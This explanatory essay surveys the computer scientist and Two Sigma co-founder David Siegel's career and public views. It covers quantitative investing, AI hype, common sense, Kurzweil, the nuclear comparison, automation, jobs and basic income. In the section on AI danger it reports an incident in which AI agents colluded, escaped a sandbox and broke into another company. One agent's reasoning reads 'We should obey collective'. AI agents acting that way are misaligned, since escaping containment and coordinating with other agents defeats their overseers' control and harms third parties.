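# David Siegel's public views on artificial intelligence, hype and technology in society

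## David Siegel's career and his approach to data and judgment

David Siegel (born 1961) is an American computer scientist, investor and philanthropist. He co-founded Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund firm that picks its investments with statistical models, and for about a decade he has argued in public about artificial intelligence. He thinks AI is useful but oversold, that automation devalues human work, that powerful algorithms need rules, and that people should develop AI in the open. (He is neither the David Siegel who ran Meetup nor the one who founded Westgate Resorts.)

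### From robotic hands to Two Sigma

Siegel learned to program on punch cards at about ten, as he told the financier Michael Milken in the Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020). One of his first paid jobs, in high school, was analyzing medical data on a computer. He graduated from Princeton in 1983, then earned a master's (1986) and a doctorate (1991) at MIT. At MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, he worked in Tomás Lozano-Pérez's group and helped develop a humanlike robotic hand, according to MIT News' *MIT welcomes David Siegel SM ’86, PhD ’91* (2026). His master's thesis dealt with contact sensors, which such a hand needs to detect that it is holding something.

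Siegel worked in the office next door to Richard Stallman, the programmer who started the free software movement. In *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, Siegel (2026) recalls defending company secrecy about code until Stallman changed his mind.

After MIT, Siegel joined D. E. Shaw, an early computer-driven hedge fund firm, and became its first chief information officer, according to the *David Siegel* profile at CBMM, MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. While there, he founded FarSight, a personal finance website that Merrill Lynch later bought. He then spent four years as chief technology officer at Tudor Investment Corporation. Its founder, Paul Tudor Jones, told Taub for *Inside the Geeky, Quirky, and Wildly Successful World of Quant Shop* (2019) that Siegel rebuilt the firm's software in "a brisk few years" and then proposed a separate trading firm that would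 run on models.

The proposed partner was John Overdeck, a mathematician then working at Amazon. Jones met him in Greenwich, Connecticut, in January 2001 and decided to provide seed money. Siegel, Overdeck and Tudor's chief financial officer, Mark Pickard, launched Two Sigma later that year. By 2019 it managed about $60 billion and employed about 1,600 people, two thirds of them in research and development.

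Siegel gave up day-to-day management in 2024 but is still co-chair. Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma explores stake sale amid founders’ governance dispute* reported in October 2026 that the firm manages about $85 billion and is considering selling a minority stake to settle a long governance dispute between Siegel and Overdeck, who each control roughly half the firm. Siegel also retains influence over how the firm is run through his representative on its two-person management committee, Seth Platt, who plans to leave once Siegel has a replacement, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Two Sigma Halted Fundraising at Its Real Estate Unit* (2026).

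Siegel spends most of his time on philanthropy, through Siegel Family Endowment, which he set up in 2011, and Open Athena, a nonprofit he founded in 2024 to bring AI engineers into university labs. He is also an MIT Innovation Fellow for the 2026-27 academic year, working on how AI can speed up scientific discovery.

### How quantitative investing works

Quantitative investing means choosing investments with statistical models run on large amounts of data. In Nautilus' *Why a Hedge Fund Started a Video Game Competition* (2017), Alfred Spector, then Two Sigma's chief technology officer, said the firm uses prices and trading volumes, company earnings, and recommendations that brokers submit through a system the firm built for the purpose. Taub sorts the firm's hundreds of models similarly, by whether they use financial statements, price and volume, events such as mergers, or those brokers'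 tips.

Spector described two ways of getting from data to a model. In the older one, a person starts with a hypothesis, such as that a certain event moves a share's price, writes it down as mathematics and tests whether it has held. The other is machine learning, which means building software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. The software learns from examples called training data, which here would be past market data paired with what the price did next. Spector called this approach harder because researchers may not know why it works, even when the result is good. Both approaches require a lot of testing, since anyone who tries enough patterns on old prices will find some that fit by luck.

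According to a press account that Low (2015) reposted, each finished model generates a proposed trade, which a second algorithm weights by factors including the model's past performance. A third algorithm checks that the trade would not leave the firm with too much money in one stock or sector, and an execution system places the order. Scientists may need weeks to perfect a model that acts in seconds, though the firm typically holds what it buys for days, weeks or months.

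Here is an example with invented numbers, which have nothing to do with Two Sigma's real models. Researchers suspect that card spending at a retailer gives an early hint about its share price. They collect five years of weekly figures for 200 retailers. For every percentage point by which spending beats analysts' expectations, they find, the shares go on to beat the market by 0.2% over the next two weeks. This week a shoe chain is 4 points above expectations, so the forecast is 0.8%. A second model, which uses only recent prices, forecasts −0.2%. The first has the better track record and gets a weight of three quarters:

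0.75 × 0.8% + 0.25 × (−0.2%) = 0.55%

Trading costs take 0.2%, which leaves an expected gain of 0.35%. The system would buy $1.5 million of shares on that forecast, but the risk program limits any single stock to $1 million. The fund buys $1 million of the shoe chain's shares and bets the same amount against a market index, so its profit depends only on how the shares perform relative to the index. The expected profit is $3,500.

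Two weeks later the shares have beaten the market by 0.1%, and after costs the fund has lost $1,000. One trade can't show whether the model was wrong. Suppose two-week results for single shares have a standard deviation of 5%. The average of *n* independent trades then has a standard error of 5%/√*n*, and it takes about 800 trades before a true edge of 0.35% is two standard errors above zero. So these firms want a lot of data and many small bets, and they need to be patient before giving up on a model.

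The weak point in that calculation is the assumption of independence. In August 2007 quantitative funds across the industry lost money together. An MIT paper that Taub quotes traced the losses to the rapid sell-off of one or more large quantitative portfolios, which hurt everyone who held similar positions. Two Sigma still finished the year in profit, and in 2008 its funds made high single-digit returns. Clients withdrew 30 to 40 percent of its assets anyway, because they needed cash and many other funds had stopped paying out.

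### What he leaves to people

Siegel's general argument for this method is that computers can find patterns in large amounts of data, and reason with them, in ways a person would find very hard. He told Milken that nearly everything that happens, down to someone buying an iPhone, is data with some bearing on the economy. The problem used to be that there was too much of it and nobody collected it systematically. Siegel Family Endowment's *About David Siegel* describes Two Sigma's founding idea as bringing "a scientific framework" to financial markets.

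Siegel gave his clearest explanation of what he means by "scientific" in the same 2020 interview, when he discussed reopening schools during the pandemic. Officials had to choose how far apart to seat children and how often to clean, which he called "complete guesswork" without data. He proposed using the same loop as in the shoe chain example, by treating the different practices already in use around the world as experiments, measuring who fell ill, and keeping what worked.

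But the loop needs someone to record the results, and Siegel was shocked at how little of that was happening. A company can get rich from a vaccine but not from a study of whether one mask protects better than another, so he thought philanthropy or government would have to pay for such studies. He also thought companies that did gather useful data might keep it to themselves as a competitive advantage. Results are easier to measure and judge in investing, because markets publish a price for every share on every trading day and more money is better than less. A school has few classrooms to compare, and someone there must first decide how much infection to accept for a given amount of learning.

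Siegel has been much bolder about investing itself. In the article that Low reposted, he said that most managers still make investments "using their brains" and called Two Sigma's systems the future of the business. Forbes' *Top Quant Hedge Funds Stand Out With Good 2015* reported that he told a conference in 2015 that eventually "no human investment manager will be able to beat the computer".

It's hard to judge that forecast so far. Taub (2020), in *Quant funds struggle in 2020*, found that well-known computer-driven firms took sharp losses that year, but Two Sigma's Absolute Return Enhanced fund returned 16% in the first nine months of 2026. Neither result is strong evidence, because he predicted only what would happen "eventually". His framing of the contest as computers against humans is also flawed, because a firm with about a thousand people in research and development is a group of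 humans, with a lot of hardware, competing against other humans.

Siegel told Milken that AI is a tool like a hammer, good or bad depending on how it is used, which leaves people to choose its purposes. He gave face recognition as an example of a use that society might object to. He also wants schools to teach children to do research and to tell fact from fiction. He does not name an investment decision in that interview that has to stay with a person. Spector came closer to naming one with his account of human hypotheses, but he answered "Not necessarily" when Nautilus asked whether a human would always be involved in interpreting what machine learning finds.

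People still make many of the decisions in the steps above. They choose which data to buy, set the $1 million cap, and judge whether a bad year means a broken model or bad luck. Someone also has to stop employees from tampering with the models, which was at issue in a case that US regulators brought against Two Sigma in 2025.

Siegel's more recent writing seems a little inconsistent with all this. In the 2026 essay he warns doctors, engineers and judges against relying on AI systems they are not allowed to examine, because a model's explanation of itself "is not an audit". Two Sigma's clients are in a similar position. Tomilson Hill, who weighed an early investment for Blackstone, knew his firm would never have access to the algorithms, and he told Taub that in the end it took "a leap of faith". The best defense is that an investor can watch the returns, whereas a patient gets one diagnosis.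 That difference is real, but the arithmetic of the shoe chain suggests that an investor may have to watch for a long time before being able to tell skill from luck.

### The written and spoken record

Siegel's signed articles are the best evidence of his views because he chose the claims and had room to give reasons. In 2017 he wrote about efficiency and the middle class in the New York Times and about personalized news feeds in Business Insider. In 2018 the Wall Street Journal published his case for steady infrastructure spending. In Wired in 2019, he and the political scientist Rob Reich urged social media companies to form a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its members under government oversight. The same year he attacked sloppy automation in the Financial Times. Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, lists two earlier Financial Times pieces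 that defend algorithms, one from June 2015 headlined "Human error is unforgivable when we shun infallible algorithms" and one from January 2019. Editors often write headlines, so "infallible" may not be his word.

Siegel wrote the 2026 Fortune essay on open source alone. His other signed piece that year, *Leaders Pivoting on Data Centers Require More Than Roads, Water, and Power* (Sonnenfeld, Siegel and Henriques, 2026), argues that politicians should make data center developers do more for the towns that host them, without shutting the industry out. Outsiders cannot tell who wrote which sentences in a co-signed article. The same will apply to *When Machines Act*, a forthcoming MIT Press book that TIME's *David Siegel* author page lists him as co-writing.

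Long conversations come next, because they show him explaining himself without a prepared text, and a full transcript lets a reader check the context. But they are also friendly. Milken mostly agreed with him, and Sal Khan, who hosted him in Homeroom with Sal Khan's *Homeroom with Sal & David Siegel* (2021), runs Khan Academy, which Siegel's endowment funds. The AI investor Kai-Fu Lee was perhaps better placed to challenge him when they shared a stage for an hour in the Milken Institute's *A Conversation With Kai-Fu Lee and David Siegel* (2019).

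Conference remarks are the weakest evidence of Siegel's views, though the most quotable. QA Financial's *Two Sigma says artificial intelligence lacks smarts* reports that he said, in about 2016, that AI had nothing resembling common sense. In June 2023 he spoke about the excitement over large language models, which are machine-learning systems trained on text that can write, answer questions and carry out tasks. Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Co-Founder David Siegel Calls AI Hype ‘Remarkable’* (2023) opens by reporting that he thought the excitement might be overblown, but it then quotes him saying only that the hype was remarkable and that he had never seen anything like it. The two claims are close, but the difference matters to a reader who wants to hold him to a prediction.

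Profiles of Siegel also need to be read with some care. He and Overdeck declined to speak to Taub in 2019, so the praise in Taub's article comes from people such as Jones, who backed the firm, and Hill, who was by then its consultant.

Siegel owns a large part of a company that sells automated judgment, so when he said in 2015 that computers would outdo human managers, he was describing his own product. But in *Devaluing Humans*, a short statement from 2021, he complains that business investment goes more and more into reducing the need for human workers. That would be an odd complaint if he were only promoting his business, so it deserves a bit more credit.

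Siegel's interest in open AI is that of a funder. He objects to the spread of closed models, which outsiders can use only through the owner's service. Open-weight models, whose learned numbers anyone can download and run, only partly satisfy him because the maker may withhold the training code and data. He uses "open-source AI" to mean that the model, code and data are all public. He responds to the objection that such releases are dangerous by arguing that they should be judged on marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. He wants government, companies and donors to pay for open-source AI, including at universities and nonprofits, and Open Athena is a nonprofit that works with universities. Fortune named both Open Athena and Two Sigma beside his byline. TIME's note on the data center article called him only "a computer scientist, entrepreneur,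 and philanthropist", and readers had to click through to his author page to learn about the hedge fund.

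## What he says AI can do, and what he calls hype

Siegel has made claims about what AI systems can do, how useful they are and how dangerous they are. These claims are worth separating because some have held up much better than others. A capable system can be of little use to a company that can't fit it into its work, and a system that isn't very capable can still be dangerous if someone puts it in charge of the wrong thing.

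### Common sense and scarce data

In May 2016 Siegel told a Milken Institute conference that he was very worried about machines taking people's jobs. Darrow (2016) reported the remark under the headline *It's Time to Really Start Worrying About a Robot Takeover*, which was much stronger than what Siegel said.

A few months later, Siegel described AI's limits at the Bloomberg Markets Most Influential Summit in New York, which Bloomberg (2016) had announced for September 28, 2016. According to QA Financial, he said that AI "doesn't have anything that resembles common sense", which he considered a key feature of intelligence. He also said that algorithms had too little training data to learn to tell objects in images apart, and that general human intelligence was "probably a long way in the future".

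Together, these complaints make one argument. Suppose a company in 2016 wants software that recognizes cups. It collects photographs, pays people to label each one "cup" or "not a cup", and lets the software adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The software learns which patterns of pixels go with the word, but not that cups hold liquid or that people drink from them. It may fail to recognize a cup on its side, in poor light, half hidden by a teapot, unless the training photographs included something similar.

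A child can recognize a cup under varied conditions because she already knows how solid objects behave and what cups are for. That background knowledge is a large part of common sense, and people don't include it when they label photographs. Software that lacks it needs examples covering the variations instead. Ten angles, ten kinds of lighting, ten backgrounds and ten degrees of concealment make 10,000 combinations for cups alone, and people have to label the pictures. AI would therefore do well where the question is fixed and examples are plentiful, and badly elsewhere. Siegel himself said that AI "will solve certain problems but not everything".

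This was fair in 2016. ImageNet, the collection researchers usually used to train and compare image software, had about 1.2 million labeled training photographs in a thousand categories, or roughly 1,200 per category. Most fields had nothing that large. Siegel's own firm, Two Sigma, had a similar problem. It was processing 22 million gigabytes of data from more than 10,000 sources, but it could still have few examples of what it wanted to predict. A share that has traded for twenty years, for instance, has only about 5,000 daily closing prices.

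The argument didn't account for a way to avoid labeling. A large language model learns mostly by predicting the next word of ordinary text. The right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and a thousand-word article yields about a thousand examples. Text also contains a lot of the background knowledge that the cup photographs lacked. For example, many stories describe a dropped glass breaking and the person who dropped it apologizing.

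As of late 2026, the claim about common sense is out of date. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, pointed to notable progress in mathematics and software engineering during 2025. In *We May Survive* (2025), he ranked AI's impact above that of computers and the internet. Since then, AI systems have proved theorems that had been open for decades, with proofs that a computer can check step by step.

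Proofs are a poor test of common sense because a mathematical problem states everything that matters. Software is a better test, since someone who asks for a change to a program leaves most of what they want unsaid. AI agents now often finish jobs of this kind that would take a skilled programmer a day, and it's hard to see how they could do that without something resembling common sense. The point about scarce data has held up better where there is no equivalent of the internet's text, as is probably the case for robots handling objects and certainly for share prices.

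"A long way in the future" has no date, so nobody can strictly call it wrong, but few people who heard it in 2016 would have expected the AI systems of 2026.

### Kurzweil and the policymakers

In March 2017 Siegel discussed AI and jobs at MIT with Andrew McAfee, who studies how technology changes the economy. Siegel criticized Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who has long forecast human-level AI by 2029 and, by 2045, a "singularity" in which people merge with far more intelligent machines. In the transcript of the Center for Brains, Minds & Machines' *EAC Panel on AI and Jobs* (2017), Siegel says that people like Kurzweil exaggerate "to a point where it creates mass confusion" among policymakers. He knew Kurzweil and thought him smart, but unhelpful to them.

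Siegel reasoned that governments need years to change taxes or training, so they have to start from an estimate of how quickly automation will arrive. He had talked to officials in government and industry and thought that they, especially those in government, lacked the perspective of the researchers in the room. That leaves officials dependent on what technologists tell them. He asked researchers for "more level-headed assessments" and wanted people at MIT to explain to the public, outside academic journals, what to expect.

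Level-headedness is a reasonable aim, but it requires knowing which forecasts are exaggerated. Siegel didn't say which of Kurzweil's he meant or offer a date of his own. Kurzweil looks more accurate so far on the speed of AI. Human-level AI by 2029 sounded eccentric to many researchers in 2017, and serious forecasters now treat it as a real possibility. This doesn't vindicate his forecast of a singularity. But an official who had planned around Siegel's "long way in the future" would have started late, so a cautious forecast can lead to policy mistakes as easily as a wild one.

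Siegel also didn't point to any decision that Kurzweil's forecasts had made worse, so the harm he described remains a guess. He was less cautious about robots, predicting in the same conversation that they would learn to cope with messy, unstructured surroundings "sooner than people think".

### "Very silly"

Bloomberg's *What do Wall Street visionaries think is the next big risk?* (January 12, 2021) is a set of interviews about the next five to ten years. Siegel's main worry was the devaluing of human work. At the end he mentioned people who say that AI is "more dangerous than nuclear weapons". He called that "very silly", saying that AI is "a very useful tool" and the question is how to use it. He named nobody, but Elon Musk had been making the comparison since 2014.

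He rejected a narrow claim. Someone could agree that AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons and still think it is very dangerous. His reason is much broader, and it doesn't quite support his conclusion, because a nuclear weapon is also a tool that people decide whether to use. If AI is safer, it must be because it can do less damage or because people can control it better.

Siegel had a good case on damage. One warhead can destroy a city center in minutes by a mechanism nobody doubts, and nine countries hold about 12,000 warheads. GPT-3, the best-known language model in January 2021, wrote plausible paragraphs but often lost coherence. Anyone who feared AI more than the bomb then was afraid of a system that did not exist yet. Even now AI has done nothing comparable to Hiroshima. Siegel could add that talk of doom distracts from slower harms, and he did complain in that interview that people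 were overlooking automation's effect on work.

But Musk and others were talking about future systems, so GPT-3's weakness doesn't rebut them. Control of AI also looks less secure than it did. Lepore (2026), in *Is A.I. Above the Law?*, describes the Hugging Face hack, an incident from the summer of 2026. OpenAI had given tasks to hundreds of AI agents, models with software that lets them use tools, and confined them to a "sandbox", a test area without direct internet access. The agents exchanged messages, got out together and broke into the company Hugging Face. One agent's record of its reasoning includes the line "We should obey collective". Lepore thinks the break-in would probably have been a felony if humans had done it.

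A hammer doesn't do this. Siegel could reply that people built the agents, set the tasks and made a leaky sandbox, so the fault still lies in how they used the tool. That is a reasonable way to assign blame but a weaker way to judge danger, because "use" now has to cover things OpenAI's rules forbade, and advice to use AI well becomes much harder to follow.

Expert opinion has also moved toward the comparison he dismissed. In May 2023 Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The historian Rutger Bregman goes further in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, likening people who dismiss the threat to those who denied climate change. That seems too strong. Climate scientists have more than a century of temperature records, but nobody has comparable evidence about the chance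 of an AI catastrophe, and well-informed people still disagree widely about it.

Siegel had used a nuclear comparison himself. I-Connect007 reported that, in a talk connected with MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing, he drew parallels between AI and *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film in which a Soviet machine automatically answers a nuclear attack by destroying all life on the earth's surface, and nobody can switch it off. Siegel called the machine an "algorithmic doomsday machine". He said computers had gone from assisting people to "routinely making decisions for people", in health care and other fields, and called for research to make algorithms unbiased, safe and secure.

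This is a better account of the danger than the one he gave in 2021. People hand a decision to a machine and then can't take it back, which can end badly even if the machine has no wishes of its own. Perhaps in 2021 he objected only to ranking AI above nuclear weapons. That ranking is still open to dispute, but "very silly" has not held up, now that people who build these systems mention them alongside nuclear war.

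### The summer of ChatGPT

Siegel's best-known remarks on hype date from June 7, 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out. He called the hype remarkable and told Bloomberg's conference that the main recent change in AI "is the awareness". He said language models had practical uses but were not yet as useful as the public imagined. Fortune (2023) reported that he saw generative AI, which produces text and images, as a logical extension of earlier work.

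Many people in finance said similar things that week. Shin (2023), in *Hedge fund billionaire Ken Griffin thinks…*, reported that Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, blamed AI developers for spreading hype. Dawn Fitzpatrick of Soros Fund Management thought that the prices of cloud and chip companies already assumed enormous growth, but her doubts were about the share prices rather than the technology, since she also expected AI's capabilities to be "exponential".

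Siegel was also much milder than some academic critics. That March the linguist Noam Chomsky had described ChatGPT-style systems as a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching", in an essay that Bregman now cites as an example of denial. Siegel said only that the public believed more about the systems than the facts supported, not that they were useless or fake.

Awareness was part of what changed, but it may not have been the main change, because the systems had also become much more capable. GPT-3 had been around since 2020, and ChatGPT let anyone use an improved version for free in a chat window. But in March 2023, three months before Siegel spoke, OpenAI released GPT-4. The company said it scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the previous model had scored in about the bottom tenth. When Hinton explained why 2025 mattered, he also mentioned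 a "dawning awareness", but he put progress in capabilities first.

The remark about usefulness was fairer. Two weeks after the conference, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. A model that needed so much checking saved less time than its fluent prose suggested. The remark no longer holds for programming, as AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. It's harder to judge outside programming, partly because Siegel was describing a gap between expectation and use, and both have grown. A proper test would involve asking managers how many hours they expect AI to save and then counting the hours it does save, and Siegel gave no figure for either.

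### The 2026 writing

Siegel's tone in 2026 is warmer. The headline of his July essay on open source presents the fight over AI as the old fight over software, "only bigger", though an editor may have chosen those words. Siegel Family Endowment's *OpEd*, a short notice about the essay, opens by describing AI as "rapidly becoming foundational infrastructure for science, education, and society". Someone who considered AI mostly hype would be unlikely to write that, though the words are the foundation's and not necessarily Siegel's.

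In August, Siegel published an article in TIME with the Yale management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques, a senior fellow at Yale, about data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. They argue that a data center's burdens, such as noise and water use, fall on the county where it is built, while its benefits are spread among users and shareholders who live elsewhere. They think sensible policy would direct some of those benefits back to the county.

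The article gives figures for both the costs and the benefits of data centers. They accounted for 63% of a rise in what customers of PJM, a power grid serving 13 states, paid to keep enough generating capacity available. That came to about $9.3 billion in one year and helped push up household bills by 1.5% to 5%. Data centers also supply as much as 31% of local revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, and skilled concrete workers who usually make $28 to $32 an hour earn $45 on data center jobs. The article concedes that most of the promised jobs are temporary and that speculators have abused the queues for grid connections, but it calls well-run projects a "once-in-a-generation" opportunity.

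Some of the evidence for the benefits comes from interested parties. One estimate of higher wages is from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, and the most enthusiastic quotation is from the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips. The 2023 question about usefulness also matters here, because if AI turns out to be less useful than its investors expect, a county that gets 31% of its revenue from data centers will be hurt financially. Loudoun seems to have planned for this, since it has put $119.7 million into a fund against a downturn.

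MIT Press plans to publish a book by the same three men, *When Machines Act* (Sonnenfeld, Siegel and Henriques, 2027), on April 20, 2027. It is about autonomous AI, systems that carry out work instead of only answering questions, and it draws on expert interviews and off-the-record talks with more than 300 chief executives. In its description of the book, MIT Press calls the arrival of such systems "the defining shift of the decade". It also says the book will help investors worried about "circular financing", in which AI suppliers put money into customers who spend it on the suppliers' products.

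So his view of what AI can do has probably changed. "The defining shift of the decade" and "the main change is the awareness" are hard to reconcile, even allowing for the three years between them and the promotional tone of book descriptions. His view of the danger shows less sign of change. The book's subtitle mentions "peril", but the description places the book between "champions" of AI and "cynics who forecast societal collapse", and says it is for "the disciplined middle".

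He has held roughly that position for a long time. When he appeared with Kai-Fu Lee in April 2019, the Milken Institute advertised the session as a change from "extreme utopian or dystopian" scenarios. The position's weakness is that it depends on where the extremes are. In 2016 a moderate could say that AI had no common sense, whereas a moderate in 2026 says that it will run errands for whole companies. Someone who always keeps to the middle will sound sensible even in years when one of the extremes is right.

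## His arguments on jobs, social media and faulty software

### Why companies replace workers

Siegel's worry about jobs doesn't depend on AI being very capable. Carrier Management reported that he told the Milken Institute conference in May 2016 that most people do "routine work and tasks", which computers were going to do better. His argument went no further than that, although the headline on Darrow's article referred to a "robot takeover". He compared workers to the horses that were replaced by the combustion engine, and said cash machines had displaced most bank tellers.

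The tellers are a bad example. The economist James Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, found that American banks employed more tellers in 2010 than in 1980, when cash machines were still rare. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Teller numbers fell later, as customers moved to their phones, so automating a task can add jobs for decades before it removes them.

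Siegel made his case at more length in a January 2017 New York Times article, *How Efficiency Is Wiping Out the Middle Class*. He argued that computers had eliminated middle-skill workers' jobs far more than trade deals or corporate greed had, and that those workers' despair had shown in the 2016 election. He wrote that competition is supposed to benefit society at large, but that "intoxication with efficiency" had made people forget this.

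He explained the mechanism two months later, in his conversation with Andrew McAfee at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds & Machines. He said he had held no views on the subject until people kept asking him. Then he looked at the start-ups seeking money from his firm and noticed that about 90% wanted to automate something a person did. He said large companies had a similar bias because investors judged them by the quarter, and a robot on the assembly line cuts costs almost at once, while a new product takes years.

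Suppose a company has $1 million to spend. It could buy software that would replace 20 clerks and save $1.2 million a year for three years, a net gain of $2.6 million. Or it could spend the same amount on a new product with a one in five chance of earning $25 million in the third year, an expected net gain of $4 million. The product would also need staff. But a manager who has to show better results by the summer would buy the software, because the product would earn nothing until the third year.

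This explains why companies neglect new products, but not quite why they replace people. The software makes money, so a patient owner would buy it too, and the 20 clerks would still lose their jobs. The 90% figure is also an impression from an unusual sample, since Siegel's venture unit looked for companies in machine learning, data science and advanced hardware.

He had better evidence that simple technology was enough to eliminate jobs. Wall Street had lost hundreds of thousands of back-office jobs over 20 years, he said, mostly to "some decent software" rather than AI. When McAfee remarked that every chief executive promised tools to help workers, Siegel answered, "They're not telling you the truth." If a tool can do the whole job, he argued, a company will try that first. The cheapest human labor gets automated last, so displaced people end up in badly paid work that hasn't been automated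 yet.

His forecast for trucking was weaker. He counted about five million drivers in the industry and calculated that a 20% cut over 15 years would eliminate a million jobs. But government figures at the time showed fewer than two million drivers of heavy trucks. Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco (2019), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, estimated that only 300,000 to 400,000 drove the long highway routes that he thought software could handle. Even losing a million jobs over 15 years would average about 67,000 a year, while US employers lay off well over a million people a month.

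### The economy of dogs

McAfee then said that clever people had predicted for 200 years that machines would leave workers with nothing to do, and had always been wrong because new industries needed people. He asked Siegel why this time should be different, which he called the toughest question he gets.

Siegel asked him to imagine an "economy of dogs". Once a dog has food and a flea collar, its life is good. Such an economy can't keep growing, because a dog won't appreciate an iPhone. Humans have limits too, he said, since they can read only so many books and take only so many vacations. He believed the American economy already met most people's needs. Any new activity therefore has to take time from an old one, which makes it hard to sell. So investors put their money into doing existing things with fewer people.

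His example was Facebook. In 2016 he had said that it needed, comparatively, "zero" workers. At MIT he said that it employed 25,000 people to serve three or four billion users, who spent 20 minutes a day on it or more. Facebook's own reports for 2017 show 18,770 employees and 1.94 billion monthly users at the end of March, and 25,105 employees and 2.13 billion users at the end of December. Using the midpoint of his range for users:

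Siegel's figures: 3.5 billion ÷ 25,000 = 140,000 users per employee

Facebook's, December 2017: 2.13 billion ÷ 25,105 ≈ 85,000 users per employee

He considerably overstated the number of users, but 85,000 per employee supports his point just as well. About 1.4 billion people used Facebook on a typical day that December. At 20 minutes each, they spent roughly 467 million hours a day on it, while 25,000 employees working eight hours put in 200,000. The employees supplied more than 2,300 hours of use for each hour they worked, compared with 20 for a yoga teacher with a class of 20.

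Siegel then imagined ten such apps. They would take up 200 minutes of everyone's day and employ perhaps 250,000 people worldwide, and he predicted "a collapse in economic activity".

That doesn't follow, because he looked at how people spend their time rather than how they spend their money. Someone who spends an evening on a free app still has her wages and can spend them on a better kitchen or a nurse for her father. Television also takes few workers per hour watched, and the economy survived even though Americans were watching nearly three hours of it a day in 2017.

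The claim that most needs were met is also hard to accept. In a Federal Reserve survey that year, four in ten adults said they couldn't cover an unexpected $400 expense without borrowing or selling something. Siegel himself said the country needed new sewers and roads, and McAfee pointed to elderly people who go days without talking to anyone. Many people still want things they can't afford, or can pay for only collectively through taxes. I think the dog comparison fails because dogs don't have needs that go unmet for lack of money.

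### Wages and basic income

In his strongest argument, Siegel said that for thousands of years societies have shared out wealth mainly by paying people for work. If machines do more of the work, output can grow while many people lose their share of it.

Technology entrepreneurs often propose a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Siegel found them strangely unconcerned, and noticed that they had rewarding jobs themselves. He suspected that people had evolved to want to work, though he admitted that this was beyond his knowledge. He also asked who would set the amount. He thought it was naive to let "some government bureaucrat" decide, and to rebuild in 20 years a system that people had refined over 10,000 years.

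McAfee added that when experimenters gave families in Seattle and Denver a guaranteed income in the 1970s, people worked less and more marriages broke up. Later researchers disputed the finding on marriage. The drop in work looks real but small. In a trial that the nonprofit OpenResearch reported in 2024, low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group.

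Siegel's question about the bureaucrat is easier to answer than he allowed, because Social Security already pays about 70 million Americans by a formula that Congress wrote. His other worry is harder to test, because everyone in these trials lived among people with jobs, and nobody has run an experiment in which work disappears.

Siegel called himself an optimist and said the real problem was the transition, which he broke into four steps:

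1. Estimate how quickly automation will change the economy.
2. Agree on what the new economy should look like.
3. Check that such an economy would be stable and not "a mythical dream".
4. Find a way there that avoids war and famine.

When someone in the audience asked who "we" were, he named MIT, academia and government, and said "this is a research problem". The estimate and the stability check are research problems, but agreeing on a goal is a political one, because more research won't settle how much a trucker's lost career should count against cheaper freight. McAfee soon pointed out that the American parties were moving apart and that the country was getting worse at making big decisions together.

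### What he would do about it

Siegel asked for more economic research, because he was surprised by how few people besides the MIT economist David Autor were studying the problem. He wanted technologists to explain soberly what was coming, which was the point of his complaint about Kurzweil. He also wanted universities to encourage students to found companies that use human labor. When people asked him for ten ideas for such companies, he declined and said they should crowdsource the ideas.

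He also wanted better service jobs, with less stigma and some prospect of rising pay. He complained that companies now give robots careers and people only jobs. A factory oils its robot, improves its programming and keeps it for its whole working life, but lays off workers when business slows. He made a similar complaint about software, saying that companies patiently fix its bugs but fire an employee who has one. Customers then meet poorly trained, poorly paid staff and decide they would prefer a machine, which he called a "diabolical race to the bottom".

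His most practical proposal was infrastructure work. He thought road and sewer work would be hard to automate for ten years and would suit men who had lost factory jobs. In his view, this work doesn't get done because a sewer has no customers the way a phone does, and voters dislike the taxes that would pay for it. McAfee replied that most rich countries manage this, so the obstacle is American politics, not economics.

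Siegel mentioned taxes as a way to push companies toward hiring, without giving details. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labor at more than 25% in the 2010s but equipment and software at about 5%. At those rates, a company can profit from replacing a worker with a machine that is slightly worse at the job. MIT News summarizes Acemoglu's broader finding as "excessive automation" that has contributed to inequality. This research supports Siegel's view of incentives better than quarterly targets do.

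By January 2021 his emphasis had changed. Siegel told Bloomberg that he was "not at all concerned that there'll be a shortage of work". He expected people to have plenty to do, but thought others might not want to pay them much for it. He recalled that Henry Ford wanted his workers to earn enough to buy his cars, so that production created good jobs and good jobs created customers. Siegel feared that the country was losing this cycle and getting a "barbell economy", in which many people do badly. He thought people were building a world "not particularly designed for humans" and measuring it by GDP, which can rise while most people are unhappy. He again used Facebook as an example, describing it as the most efficient way to socialize but perhaps not one that anybody should want.

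This argument is better than the one about dogs, and the two don't fit together well. If people run out of wants, work should run out too, but pay alone could be a problem without any limit on human demand.

### What the labor market shows

The history of new occupations partly supports McAfee's objection. Autor and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared census lists of job titles and found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. Until about 1980, much of the new work was middle-paid factory and office work, but since then it has mostly been highly paid professional work or low-paid service work. This pattern is close to the one in the charts McAfee showed at MIT and to Siegel's barbell.

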